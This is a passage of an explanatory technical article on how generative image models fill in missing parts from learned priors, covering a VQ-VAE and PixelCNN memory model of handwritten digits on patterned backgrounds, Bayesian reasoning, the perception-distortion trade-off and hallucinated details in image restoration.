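# Prior-driven completion in generative models: when plausible filling-in replaces faithful recall

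## How an image is stored in part and rebuilt from learned patterns

In prior-driven completion, a generative model takes part of an image and fills in the rest using patterns learned from its training images. The filled-in part usually fits the surviving part, but it may differ from the original, especially if the original was unusual.

In *A Model of Semantic Completion in Generative Episodic Memory*, Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues (2022) trained an image model on handwritten digits with patterned backgrounds. The digits 0 to 3 always stood above triangles, 4 to 6 above squares and 7 to 9 above circles, so every 5 in the training set came with squares. They then gave the model a 5 above circles and stored only part of its encoding. When the stored part contained nothing of the background, the model usually returned a 5 above squares, which fit the training set but not the original image.

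The *prior* is what a model has learned from its training data about which images are likely, before it receives any particular image. Here it includes the rule that 5s go with squares. The *memory trace* is the part of the encoded image that the system keeps and can use at recall. *Completion*, which Fayyaz and colleagues call semantic completion, means filling in whatever the trace lacks with values the model predicts. A completed image is *faithful* if it matches the particular original, and *plausible* if it is likely under the prior. If the original 5 had been above squares, the same output would have been both faithful and plausible, though the model would have worked in exactly the same way.

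Engineers who study image coding draw nearly the same line. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) separates distortion, the distance between an output and its own input, from perceptual quality, the distance between the distribution of outputs and the distribution of natural images. A decoder that ignored its input and returned random natural images would score perfectly on perceptual quality and very badly on distortion. (Perceptual quality in this sense describes a whole population of outputs, whereas "plausible" can describe a single picture.)

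### From picture to index matrix

Fayyaz and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum built their model to explain human episodic memory, the memory of events a person has lived through. They hypothesize that the hippocampus keeps selected aspects of an episode and the neocortex fills in the rest from general knowledge. They do not suggest that the brain uses the two networks they chose. In the model, the program writes the trace to a variable and reads it back unchanged. This is a crude picture of the hippocampus, but it helps the analysis because no error in the recalled image can come from decay of the trace. Every error arises either in the coding of the image or because the program discarded something and replaced it with something else.

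The first network is a vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, a design that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image into a code, the decoder turns the code back into an image, and training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. In a VQ-VAE, the code may contain only entries from a finite list called the codebook.

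A plain digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 × 28 pixels. The encoder is a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image. It outputs a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, each with 64 numbers describing the image around one location. Because the grid keeps the rough layout of the image, the program can later drop one region and keep another. At this stage, the grid holds 3,136 numbers, four times as many as the 784 pixel values in the image.

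The saving comes from the codebook, which in this model holds 20 vectors of the same length, each with its own number. At every grid position the VQ-VAE finds the entry closest to the feature vector and records that entry's number:

z(i, j) = argminₗ ‖ v(i, j) − eₗ ‖

In this rule, v(i, j) is the feature vector at row i and column j, eₗ is the codebook entry with number l, and the bars denote ordinary distance. "Argmin" gives the l with the smallest distance. The resulting grid of 49 code numbers is the *index matrix*. The program can now drop the feature vectors, since the decoder works from the codebook entries with those numbers.

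The compression ratio is the number of bits in the image divided by the number in its index matrix. A pixel with 256 possible grey values takes 8 bits, so the image takes 28 × 28 × 8 = 6,272 bits. A choice among 20 codes takes log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, so the index matrix takes 7 × 7 × 4.32, or about 212 bits. The ratio is 29.6. Van den Oord's group had done the same calculation for colour photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, which their VQ-VAE reduced to a 32 × 32 grid with 512 possible codes. That ratio was about 42.6, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. Both figures leave out the codebook and the decoder's weights, which all images share. The ratio for the digit image is so high partly because the decoder's weights, rather than the index matrix, hold much of the information needed to draw a digit.

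The codebook is itself a product of training. Its entries start at random, and the whole VQ-VAE then learns by reducing a loss with three terms:

L = −log p(x | e) + ‖ sg[v] − e ‖² + β ‖ v − sg[e] ‖²

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the image x. In the second and third, "sg" (stop-gradient) holds the bracketed quantity constant when gradients are computed, so the second term moves codebook entries towards the feature vectors and the third keeps the encoder's output close to the entries. The weight β sets the strength of the third term. Choosing the nearest entry is a discrete step with no usable gradient, so the training procedure copies the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output.

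Over many images, the codebook entries settle on patterns that recur in the training data. Chalcroft (2026), in *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation*, applied the same kind of codebook to small chest X-rays and described the entries as converging on representative patches. The program replaces an odd stroke with the nearest common one, so the prior already has some effect before the program discards any of the grid. Fayyaz and colleagues count this as an advantage with noisy images, because it pulls the code back towards familiar patterns.

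This influence is local, though. Because patches combine freely, a VQ-VAE trained on the digits 0 to 4 can represent 5 to 9 equally well. It can also represent a 5 above circles, because circles occur in training under 7, 8 and 9, and the nearest-entry rule does not make the bottom of the grid depend on the top. The squares that appear at recall must therefore come from the second network.

### Filling the gap

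Between the two networks, the program cuts the index matrix, keeping the first part, counted row by row from the top left, and discarding the rest. Fayyaz and colleagues treat this as a simple form of selective attention and call the percentage kept the *attention level*, which is unrelated to the attention mechanism in a transformer. Later papers from Bochum instead give the percentage discarded, called the *masking level*.

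Images with backgrounds measure 32 × 32 pixels and are encoded as 8 × 8 indices, so the compression ratio stays at 29.6. At an attention level of 50%, the trace of the image showing a digit 5 above circles consists of the upper four rows, or 32 indices. These take about 138 bits, compared with 8,192 for the full image. The circles are the background and fill only the lower half of the image, so the trace contains none of the indices from the rows that encoded them.

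The second network, a PixelCNN, has to supply the other 32. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, designed it to generate images pixel by pixel. It is an *autoregressive model*: it produces a sequence one element at a time and predicts each element from those before it. The sequence runs in reading order, along each row and then down to the next, and the probability of a whole image x is a product of predictions:

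p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The product is exact, because the chain rule of probability applies to any joint distribution, with the variables in any order. The network learns the individual factors from examples. To stop it from using pixels it has yet to predict, the designers set to zero all filter weights that would let in pixels below the current one or to its right. The Bochum group uses a revised version that van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues describe in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016). This version adds gates, which multiply signals inside the network and help it model more complex functions. It also removes a blind spot that could hide up to a quarter of the earlier pixels from a prediction.

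Fayyaz and colleagues run the PixelCNN on the index matrix rather than the pixels. For a picture with a background, this requires at most 64 predictions among 20 codes, instead of 1,024 predictions among 256 grey values. They train the VQ-VAE first, then train the PixelCNN on the index matrices the VQ-VAE produces. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), an essay on this two-stage method, notes that the encoder stays frozen during the second stage and that the decoder isn't used until it is time to produce images. In the VQ-VAE literature, "prior" means the distribution over codes, which the second network learns.

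Completion uses the same product with its first factors already settled. If the trace contains the first m of n indices, the probability of any particular filling is

p(xₘ₊₁, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₘ) = p(xₘ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₘ) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The program draws index m + 1 at random from the predicted distribution, appends it to the trace, and repeats this until it reaches the last corner.

For the 5 above circles, the first draw is index 33, at the left edge of the fifth row. In the training set, squares always appeared below an upper half like this one, so a well-trained PixelCNN places most of the probability on codes that draw parts of squares. Index 34 then depends on the 32 stored indices and the newly generated index 33. After a few more draws, the generated indices also indicate squares, which makes squares even more probable in later draws. The stored indices don't include the circles,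 so a second picture with the same upper indices and squares underneath would leave an identical trace, and the PixelCNN would assign both pictures the same probabilities.

Because each index is drawn at random, one trace can produce many pictures. Fayyaz and colleagues show three different completions for each of their example traces. Van den Oord and colleagues had earlier completed partly hidden photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, and noted that their model could easily produce millions of completions of the same image. They attribute the variety to the training objective, which rewards a model for spreading probability over everything that might follow. At an attention level of zero, Fayyaz and colleagues' procedure generates a new image from nothing, which they compare to dreaming. This is similar to the decoder in *Rethinking Lossy Compression* that ignores its input, whose pictures can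 be entirely plausible but would match a given original only by accident.

Finally, the decoder looks up the codebook vector for every index and passes the full grid through a network that mirrors the encoder, producing an image of the original size. By this point the index matrix has no gap, and nothing in it marks which entries came from the trace. The decoder processes all the entries the same way, so the invented squares need not look any less certain than the remembered 5. The program could report which indices it filled in, since the position of the cut is available to it, but the image does not show them.

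The cut always removes the lower rows because the PixelCNN predicts each index only from those earlier in the reading order. Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues (2021) explain in the preprint of the paper that the network cannot use known values in the bottom right corner to predict the rest of the image. Later models therefore replace it with a masked transformer, which learns to predict randomly hidden indices from the visible ones on every side. The kept indices can then lie anywhere in the grid, and the transformer can fill many gaps at the same time.

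The best-known design of this kind is MaskGIT (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It proposes a value for every gap at once, keeps the values to which it assigned the highest probability, hides the others again and repeats. Eight such rounds produce an image that would take a sequential model 256 steps. Chalcroft notes that MaskGIT, unlike a sequential model, does not define one exact joint distribution over the whole grid, because within a round it draws each position separately, given only what is already visible. The formula for completion above therefore does not exactly describe what MaskGIT does.

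In *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past*, Righetti, Fayyaz and colleagues (2025) combined a VQ-VAE with a transformer and kept a random subset of the indices. In *Attention rules Episodic Memory*, Fayyaz, Cheng and Wiskott (2025) instead used the transformer's uncertainty to choose which indices to keep. They describe recall as a competition between the memory trace and the prior, which also fits the older PixelCNN model. With 32 indices from the digit and none from the background, the trace contains no background information that could counter the squares.

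### Loss by compression and loss by selection

The image of the 5 above circles loses information twice, first through compression, when the codebook replaces its feature vectors, and then through selection, when the program drops half the indices. Fayyaz and colleagues compare compression to an mp3 file, which aims to discard only what is irrelevant or easy to recover from the remaining data, so the same song comes back with some noise. They illustrate selection with a picture of a water mill at a creek. A viewer attends to the mill and ignores the creek. When recalling the mill, the viewer probably adds a creek, since mills tend to have one, but it may look very different from the one in the picture, and the viewer is probably unaware of the substitution. Fayyaz and colleagues call what remains after both losses the gist.

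The model loses information at two separate steps, first when it compresses the image and then when it stores only some of the indices, so the two effects are easy to tell apart. When the trace holds all 64 indices, the PixelCNN fills in nothing, and any remaining error comes from compression. When it holds 32, the PixelCNN generates the background.

Outside this model the distinction is harder to maintain, since severe enough compression also leaves details to be filled in from the prior. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues compressed 84 × 84 colour frames from DeepMind Lab, a simulated three-dimensional environment, into three indices with 512 possible values each. This reduced each frame from 169,344 bits to 27. Much of the scene survived, including the layout of the room and the nearby walls, but the code did not store the pixel values of the textures. A PixelCNN generated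 those afresh, even though the encoder had received the complete frames.

In a 2016 paper on conditional PixelCNNs, van den Oord and colleagues built an autoencoder with a PixelCNN as its decoder and passed only 10 or 100 numbers from the encoder to the decoder. Given a small picture of people in a room, the model generated several different rooms with people in them instead of reproducing the original. The researchers had partly expected this. If the decoder can supply the fine detail of natural images by itself, the encoder doesn't need to encode as much of it, and training pushes the limited code towards more abstract content. A stronger prior can therefore change what the system stores as well as what it adds afterwards.

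The mp3 and the mill differ in whether the remaining data still determine the missing part. If a wall texture did not fit into 27 bits, the rebuilt texture is as much an invention as the creek. Selection is useful for research because the experimenter knows exactly which indices are missing and can restore them a few at a time.

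## When probability theory predicts a plausible but wrong completion

Given only the upper half of an image that shows a 5 above circles, a PixelCNN can fill in squares even if nothing went wrong in its training. *Locally Masked Convolution for Autoregressive Models* (Jain, Abbeel and Pathak, 2020) explains that training such a model means raising the average log-probability of the training images, which moves the model's distribution towards the one those images came from. At the limit, the model would fill every gap from p(missing | kept), which is how often each possible missing part accompanies the part that survives. Suppose 98 in every 100 images with a certain upper half continue with squares. The model then gives squares a probability of 98%, which suits those 98 images and is badly wrong for the other two. More training on the same kind of images won't correct the error for those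 two, because it only brings the model's probabilities closer to the same frequencies.

Bayes' rule describes how the probabilities change once the trace also includes some of the background. Let b be the background and k the background elements in the trace. The prior p(b) is already conditioned on the digit, which is also in the trace.

p(b | k) = p(k | b) p(b) / Σ p(k | b′) p(b′)

The likelihood p(k | b) is the probability of finding the elements k in an image whose background is b. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible backgrounds b′ and makes the posterior probabilities p(b | k) add up to one. Bayesian accounts of human memory use the same rule to combine general knowledge with a noisy trace. Nagy, Török and Orbán note in *Optimal forgetting* (2020) that, on this view, some distortions are adaptive even when the goal is accurate recall.

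### How many clues it takes

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a trained model. Let the prior for the background behind a 5 be 98% squares, 1% circles and 1% triangles. The original has circles. Each background element in the trace is five times as likely to occur with circles as with either alternative, and the elements are independent once the background is fixed, so their likelihoods multiply. After n elements, the probability of circles is

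5ⁿ × 0.01 / (5ⁿ × 0.01 + 0.98 + 0.01) = 5ⁿ / (5ⁿ + 99)

| Background elements kept | Circles | Squares | Triangles | Most probable background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 98.0% | 1.0% | Squares |
| 1 | 4.8% | 94.2% | 1.0% | Squares |
| 2 | 20.2% | 79.0% | 0.8% | Squares |
| 3 | 55.8% | 43.8% | 0.4% | Circles |
| 4 | 86.3% | 13.5% | 0.1% | Circles |

The odds of circles against squares start at 1 to 98, and each element multiplies them by five. The evidence builds steadily, but the most probable answer changes only at the third element, when the odds pass even. An observer who saw only the most probable answer might conclude that the first two elements had no effect.

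With equal priors for the three backgrounds, a single element would have put the probability of circles at 71%. The lopsided prior means this picture needs more elements to get the correct answer, but it also makes ordinary pictures easy. For a 5 above squares, the prior gives the right answer, "squares", even when the trace contains no background. Assuming independence overstates the evidence, because neighbouring indices that cover parts of the same circle partly repeat each other. A real index matrix would probably need more than three such indices to reach the same probability.

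If the prior for circles is exactly zero, no number of circle elements could make circles the answer, because zero multiplied by 5ⁿ is still zero. With a prior of one in a million, nine elements would be enough.

This matters for the Bochum model, because its training set contained no 5 above circles. A model that counted combinations would give that one a prior of zero. If it were also given a piece of a circle that never occurs with squares, it could not apply Bayes' rule, because every term would be zero. A neural network's final layer, by contrast, normally gives every code some positive probability, and the network may carry over what it has learned about circles from the 7s, 8s and 9s. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore expected that their PixelCNN might infer an incongruent background if the trace held enough pieces of it. The training data do not determine how many pieces are enough,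 because that depends on how the network generalises to a combination it was not trained on.

### Four routes to the wrong background

The simplest way to get squares is to keep no information about the circles, so that the prior alone determines the output. Dupont and Suresha (2018), in *Probabilistic Semantic Inpainting with Pixel Constrained CNNs*, show the same effect with partly hidden digits and faces. Their model generated several other digits from the visible pixels of a 7, all consistent with those pixels. It generated both men and women from part of a man's face. Even a better decoder could not reliably recover the original from the visible pixels alone, so the only remedy is to keep more of the image.

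In another case, the trace contains evidence of the circles and the model uses it, but the prior outweighs it, as in the table's one-element and two-element rows. Keeping more elements would help, as would training on images in which 5s appear above circles more often.

The trace may also contain a clue that the model doesn't use. In a model that generates elements in a fixed order, a piece of circle in the bottom right corner has no influence on the elements generated before it. The remedy is to predict the elements in a different order, leaving the trace unchanged.

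Finally, the kept elements may themselves change. Suppose noise turns one of the three circle elements in the example into an element that favours squares five to one. The probability of circles falls from 56% to 4.8%, the same as with only one circle element. The codebook can similarly distort an unusual stroke, but it helps when the image is noisy. Fayyaz and colleagues added pixel noise to digits and found that a classifier recognised the reconstructions best when the model quantized the codes. What is kept can also change if a program re-encodes a recalled image and stores the result, because the new trace then includes the invented squares as if they had been observed.

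Only some of these errors override a stored detail. If the trace never held the circles, there was nothing to override, as with the 5 above circles when the program keeps only the upper 32 indices. An unread clue was stored, but it doesn't count either, because the prior determined the result only when the model failed to use the clue. An outweighed clue does count, although the Bochum program copies kept indices into the final grid unchanged, so the fragment of circle survives in the picture and the prior overrides only what the fragment implied about the rest. An altered element counts if a step that depends on learned patterns changes it after storage. It doesn't count if the codebook replaced it before storage, because the trace never contained the original detail, or if random noise alone corrupted it, because no prior was involved.

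### What a fixed order leaves unread

In the Bochum group's PixelCNN experiments, every kept index comes before every missing one, so the model can use all the kept indices when it fills in the rest. If the top half of an image is missing instead, a model that generates from top to bottom can't use the visible lower half to fill it in.

In principle the model still contains the answer. The product of its predictions gives a probability for every complete image, including images whose lower half matches the trace. Jain and colleagues write out the calculation for a single missing first pixel:

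p(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) / Σ p(x₁′, x₂, …, xₙ)

The sum has one term for every possible value x₁′ of the missing pixel, and each term requires the network to evaluate a complete image. The Bochum model has 20 codes, so one missing index requires 20 evaluations, and 32 missing indices would require 20³², or about 4 × 10⁴¹. The network provides direct predictions for only one order.

Jain and colleagues therefore built a convolutional network that can use several orders with the same weights. The order determines which neighbouring pixels the network hides at each location. At test time they choose an order that passes through the visible region first, so that the network predicts every missing pixel from all of the visible ones. This lets them measure the effect of order alone. On black-and-white MNIST digits with the top half hidden, the same weights and visible half gave the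 true top half an average negative log-likelihood of 41.76 nats (natural-logarithm units) with an unfavourable order and 34.99 with a favourable one. Lower is better, and the favourable order made the true top half about 870 times as probable, taking the geometric mean over the test images.

The freedom to choose an order has limits. On small colour photographs, a network trained on eight zigzag paths did 28% worse by the same kind of measure when tested in ordinary reading order, which was not in its training. On digits, a network did only 5% worse on a zigzag path held back from training, since that path resembled the seven it was trained on.

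A model may not use the visible pixels properly even when it has access to them. Dupont and Suresha first supplied all the visible pixels to a PixelCNN as an additional input, and the network largely ignored them. Its completions matched the visible pixels worst when only the bottom of the image was visible, because the additional input was then the model's only source of information about those pixels. They then built a separate network for the visible pixels and combined its output with the PixelCNN's. This worked much better, but training still tended to neglect the new network until they added a loss term that rewarded it for predicting the image by itself. They suspect that a pixel's immediate neighbours predict it so well that training gives little weight to more distant evidence. Even the improved model sometimes painted a blue eye next to a visible dark one. It had the information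 about the dark eye but gave it too little weight.

*Unlocking Any-Order Generation in Pretrained Autoregressive Image Models* (2026) describes reading order as typical of standard autoregressive image models and attributes their failures at filling interior gaps to this structure. Its method gradually adapts an existing model from reading order to fully random orders, while telling the network which position to predict next. The network needs this information because the same context calls for different values at different positions. The model in *Autoregressive Image Generation with Randomized Parallel Decoding* (2025) also receives the target position, and it can fill gaps without special training for the task.

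Training on random orders is not enough. RAR, a method that *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) reviews, starts with random orders but returns to reading order by the end of training, and it generates images in reading order. A grid of 64 indices has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and *Distilling Specialized Orders for Visual Generation* (2025) reports that models which learn to handle any order are more complex and perform worse. In that paper, fine-tuning an any-order model on orders derived from its own confidence recovered some of the loss, improving its FID score on ImageNet photographs from 2.39 to 2.17. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so the improvement concerns plausibility and is little evidence of whether the model restores a particular original more faithfully.

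### Sampling, choosing and averaging

Even an exact posterior does not determine which picture to return. With two circle elements in the trace, circles have a probability of about 20%. A program that samples will draw circles in one completion out of five. A program that takes the most probable background will return squares every time. A third option is to average all the possible pictures, weighted by their probabilities, which produces a faint pattern of circles beneath a stronger pattern of squares. (The averaging has to take place in the pixels, because code numbers are only labels: the average of codes 3 and 17 is not a shape halfway between them.)

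A single pixel is enough to compare the three. In this example, which leaves out triangles, the pixel is white (1) in the circle background and black (0) in the square background. The posterior probability is 20% for circles and 80% for squares. The table shows the expected squared error for each of the three.

| Method | Original has circles | Original has squares | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
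| Average (returns 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Most probable (returns 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Random sample (returns 1 or 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Averaging has the lowest overall error, but it returns a dark grey that occurs in neither background. Taking the most probable value always restores the ordinary original correctly, but never the unusual one. Sampling has a one-in-five chance of restoring the unusual original correctly, but it also gets some ordinary ones wrong.

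The sample's error of 0.32 is exactly twice the minimum of 0.16, and this holds for any posterior. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove it for whole images. Let x be the original, y the trace, m the posterior average and x̂ a random sample from p(x | y). The error of the sample splits into two parts:

x − x̂ = (x − m) − (x̂ − m)

Squaring and taking the expectation E gives

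E‖x − x̂‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖x̂ − m‖² − 2E[(x − m) · (x̂ − m)]

The program draws x̂ using only the trace, so the sample and the original are independent given the trace. Both also have average m, so the last term is zero. The first two terms are equal because the sample and the original follow the same distribution, p(x | y). The total is therefore 2E‖x − m‖², where E‖x − m‖² is the minimum mean squared error, since no estimate has a lower error than the posterior average m. Half of the sample's error comes from the information missing from the trace, and half from the random draw.

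Choosing the most probable image, rather than averaging the possibilities or sampling one, can turn a noisy digit into a blank. Blau and Michaeli drew images at random from a set of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks, added noise, and then removed it with different methods. Averaging produced blurred digits, while choosing the most probable image produced a blank more often as the noise grew. Ten out of eleven images in the set showed a digit, but each individual digit image had a prior probability of only 1 in 59,400, whereas the blank image had a prior of 1 in 11. The most probable answer therefore depends on whether the program compares categories, where a digit is likelier, or complete images, where the blank is.

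### The perception–distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli, who also wrote *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, turn these examples into a general result about the same two measures, distortion and perceptual quality. They ask for the best perceptual quality possible when average distortion may not exceed D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here Δ is the dissimilarity between an original X and its output X̂, and d is the divergence between their distributions, with zero as the perfect score. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D increases. For most common divergences the curve is also convex, so near the point of least distortion, reducing distortion slightly further greatly reduces perceptual quality. The result holds for any distortion measure, including squared error and measures that compare image features extracted by a neural network, although in their tests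 the trade-off was milder for measures that capture semantic similarity.

Samples from the exact posterior, taken over all traces together, have the same distribution as the originals, so their perceptual quality is perfect, and their squared error is twice the minimum. Perfect perceptual quality therefore never requires more than twice the minimum error, and it may require less. In one of Blau and Michaeli's examples, a normally distributed quantity with variance 1 is observed through noise of the same variance. The posterior average has a squared error of 0.5, and a posterior sample has an error of 1. The average varies too little across observations, but multiplying it by √2 restores the original distribution with an error of only 0.586. This is the lowest error possible with perfect perceptual quality, according to a formula by Freirich and colleagues that *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026)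 restates. In that formula, the squared error that perfect perceptual quality adds to the minimum equals the square of the distance between the distribution of originals and the distribution of posterior averages.

Real systems show a similar pattern. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs fourfold, and none had both the lowest distortion and the best perceptual quality. The methods with the most natural-looking results had root-mean-square errors nearly √2 times the lowest, or almost twice the squared error. This closely matches the theory, though these networks did not sample from an exact posterior and the theorem does not predict their individual scores.

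A decoder can score almost perfectly on perceptual quality while getting unusual originals wrong. Under the earlier prior of 98% squares, a decoder that puts squares under every 5 whose background is missing gets only 2% of the backgrounds wrong. Blau and Michaeli give a formula for how often an ideal observer could tell real images from a decoder's output. If everything else in the pictures is perfect, the formula gives 51% here, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A decoder that sampled backgrounds from the prior would bring the figure down to exactly 50%. Its outputs would include circles at the correct overall rate of 1%, but nearly all of them would appear under 5s that originally had squares, and 99% of the 5s that originally had circles would lose them.

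*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) presents Blau and Michaeli's later work as an extension of Shannon's theory of compression that adds a limit on perceptual quality to the usual limit on the number of bits. Other recent work is more directly about when a restored image will contain false details.

### Hallucination in image restoration

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) replace distortion with uncertainty, which they measure by the entropy power of the error. Entropy power measures how widely the errors spread, and it equals the variance when the errors follow a bell curve. A task's inherent uncertainty is the spread of originals that remains once the trace is known, and no method can go below it. The researchers prove that any method with perfect perceptual quality has at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

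The factor of two again comes from comparing two independent draws, but Cohen and colleagues set a stricter standard for perceptual quality. Blau and Michaeli compare all outputs with all originals, while Cohen and colleagues compare them separately for each trace, so a perfect method has to produce the full range of originals that could have left that trace. The rescaled average in the bell-shaped example would fail because it gives only one answer per trace. This difference explains why Blau and Michaeli find that plausibility need at most double the squared error, while Cohen and colleagues find that it must at least double the uncertainty.

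In tests on enlarging photographs and filling gaps in them, Cohen and colleagues found no method that combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. They could not measure entropy reliably for images with so many pixels, so they used an upper bound based on the covariance of the errors. The experiments therefore support the direction of the trade-off better than the exact factor. The researchers also equate hallucination with uncertainty, which is an average over many images and cannot be used to identify a false detail in a single image.

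Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, reach a related limit without using probabilities. An inverse problem means recovering an image from an incomplete or noisy measurement, such as a medical scan or, in the present case, a memory trace. For each measurement, they consider the feasible set, which contains every realistic image that could have produced it, and the set's diameter, the largest distance between two of its members. Suppose a decoder returns only realistic images that agree with the measurement, and its answers for a given measurement all lie within less than half the diameter of one another. Then the decoder will produce a false detail for at least one image in the feasible set, because answers that close together cannot be near both of the set's two most distant members.

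The 5s with different backgrounds fit this description. If the trace holds only the upper half, a 5 above squares and a 5 above circles belong to the same feasible set. A decoder that always fills in squares will be wrong whenever the original had circles, and vice versa. Iagaru and colleagues point out that the limit does not depend on the type of decoder, and that lowering it requires a different measurement. They also prove that when a decoder's outputs agree with the measurement, a false detail can change the measurement by no more than twice the noise level. Checking the output against the kept data will therefore not reveal the false detail, because the upper rows are the same with squares or circles. The theorem guarantees only that the decoder will add false details for some image. Estimating how often such images occur requires the prior.

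How an error arises affects how easily a viewer can notice it. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artifacts, which viewers can often spot from the output alone, from plausible details that only a comparison with the original can expose. A model that generates squares without using a kept corner of circles may leave a visible clash where the two patterns meet. If the trace never contained the circles, the finished picture has no such seam. Plausible errors are hard to collect for study because someone has to label them first, and *HalluGen* (2025) reports that experts disagree widely about the labels. The paper avoids this problem by deliberately inserting false details into restored images, so the errors are known in advance.

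## The digit experiments: how recall changes with the share of the image kept

Fayyaz and colleagues tested how much of an unusual picture the trace must contain for their model to recall it correctly. They trained both networks only on congruent pictures, in which every digit appears above its usual shapes. They then stored both congruent pictures and incongruent ones, such as a 5 above circles, at three attention levels, and the PixelCNN filled in the rest.

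The design imitates an experiment on people. In *Where was the toaster?*, Zöllner, Klein and colleagues (2022) put household objects in expected or unexpected rooms of a virtual flat and later asked participants which room each object had been in. The simulation replaces the object with a digit and the room with a background.

A small convolutional network classifies the digit in each recalled picture. If the result differs from the original digit, the object counts as not remembered and the picture is excluded from the analysis. Otherwise, a second program compares the background with the three patterns and picks the one with the smallest mean squared error.

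Recall of an incongruent picture can then have three outcomes. If the original was a 5 above circles, a recalled picture with circles is an *episodic* recall, because it matches the original. One with squares is a *semantic* recall, because it matches only the training rule. One with triangles matches neither and is a *wrong* recall. If the original was a 5 above squares, squares are correct and both other backgrounds are wrong.

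The digit classifier is 99% accurate on test images. Fayyaz and colleagues trained it on digits with both congruent and incongruent backgrounds, to keep it from learning to classify an unclear digit as a 5 based on squares in the background.

### Three, 33 and 40 indices

The attention levels are 5%, 52% and 63%. The index matrix of a picture with a background has 64 entries, so these percentages correspond to 3, 33 and 40 whole indices. The first 32 indices cover the upper half of the picture.

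| Attention level | Indices kept | From the upper half | From the background half | Size of trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 13 bits |
| 52% | 33 | 32 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 143 bits |
| 63% | 40 | 32 of 32 | 8 of 32 | 173 bits |

From 5% to 52%, the trace gains 30 indices, only one of them from the background, so this step mostly adds the digit. The step from 52% to 63% is smaller in percentage points but mostly adds background, giving the trace eight times as many background indices as it had at 52%.

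At 5%, the trace contains almost nothing about either. Its three indices represent a strip in the top left corner, about 4 pixels high and 12 wide. That corner is nearly always black in MNIST pictures, so a 5 and a 0 would usually produce the same three indices.

The border between digit and background is slightly less sharp than it appears in the table. The encoder's first two layers use filters three pixels wide and move them two steps at a time. After these layers, each feature vector depends on a block of 7 × 7 pixels, although neighbouring vectors are only four pixels apart. If the third layer's filters are also three wide, the block grows to 15 × 15, and an index in the fourth row could depend on the first few pixel rows of the background. Fayyaz and colleagues say that a trace of 50% or less has no background information. Such a trace does leave out every index assigned to the lower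 half, but the indices it keeps may still carry some information from background pixels.

The preprint and the published paper treat the middle level, 52%, differently. In the 2021 preprint, Fayyaz and colleagues described it as only the top half of the picture and expected the model to fill in the congruent background. In the published version, they expected this only at 5% and listed 52% among the levels at which the trace preserves some of the background. The arithmetic supports the published version, but only by one index.

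### What the model recalled

Fayyaz and colleagues could roughly predict the results before running the simulation. Without background information, the PixelCNN should usually produce the congruent background, and otherwise the other two should be equally likely. The more of the background it receives, the more likely it should be to continue the original pattern.

The results mostly followed this pattern. At the lowest attention level, semantic recall was the most common outcome for incongruent pictures, and episodic and wrong recalls were about equally common. Higher levels raised accuracy for both kinds of picture, but much more for incongruent ones, since the model recalled congruent backgrounds well at every level. When it got an incongruent background wrong, it returned the congruent background more often than the third one.

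Congruent pictures still had an advantage when 63% of the image was kept. At that share, the trace of a 5 above circles includes a complete row of indices from the circle pattern, yet the model still sometimes recalled another background. The program copies kept indices into the final grid unchanged, so such a picture should still contain a band of the original circles at the top of its background. The scoring cannot register this mixture because the second program assigns one of three patterns to the whole background.

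The model often recalled the incongruent background, although its training set contained no digits on incongruent backgrounds. The PixelCNN had evidently learned enough about digits and backgrounds separately to continue a row of circles under a 5. Fayyaz and colleagues say it can "disentangle digit and background" and combine them in a new way.

They had earlier tried an ordinary variational autoencoder, which compresses the whole picture into a single feature vector instead of a grid. They could not use it for this experiment because it could not represent pictures unlike those in its training set. If a model can't represent a 5 above circles even when given the complete picture, its errors are weak evidence of how memory and prior compete.

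Much of the result at the lowest level follows from a single number. Let q be the probability that the PixelCNN, having produced a certain digit, also produces that digit's usual background. The three stored indices are practically the same whether the original had squares or circles, so q should be the same for both. This gives the following shares among the pictures that pass the digit test:

congruent originals: correct = q

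incongruent originals: semantic = q, episodic = wrong = (1 − q) / 2

In an illustrative case where q is 90%, the model would recall 90% of congruent backgrounds correctly. For incongruent pictures, 90% of its recalls would be semantic, 5% episodic and 5% wrong. Fayyaz and colleagues explain the equal shares of episodic and wrong recall by the same symmetry. An episodic recall at this level is therefore a lucky guess, even though the recalled picture matches the original.

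The paper scores only three levels, with none between 3 and 33 indices or between 33 and 40. It also shows a series of example reconstructions in which the trace grows by two indices at a time. Each is a single random draw, so the series illustrates the change from one background to another but is not enough to estimate how many background indices the model typically needs.

### The pictures left out of the count

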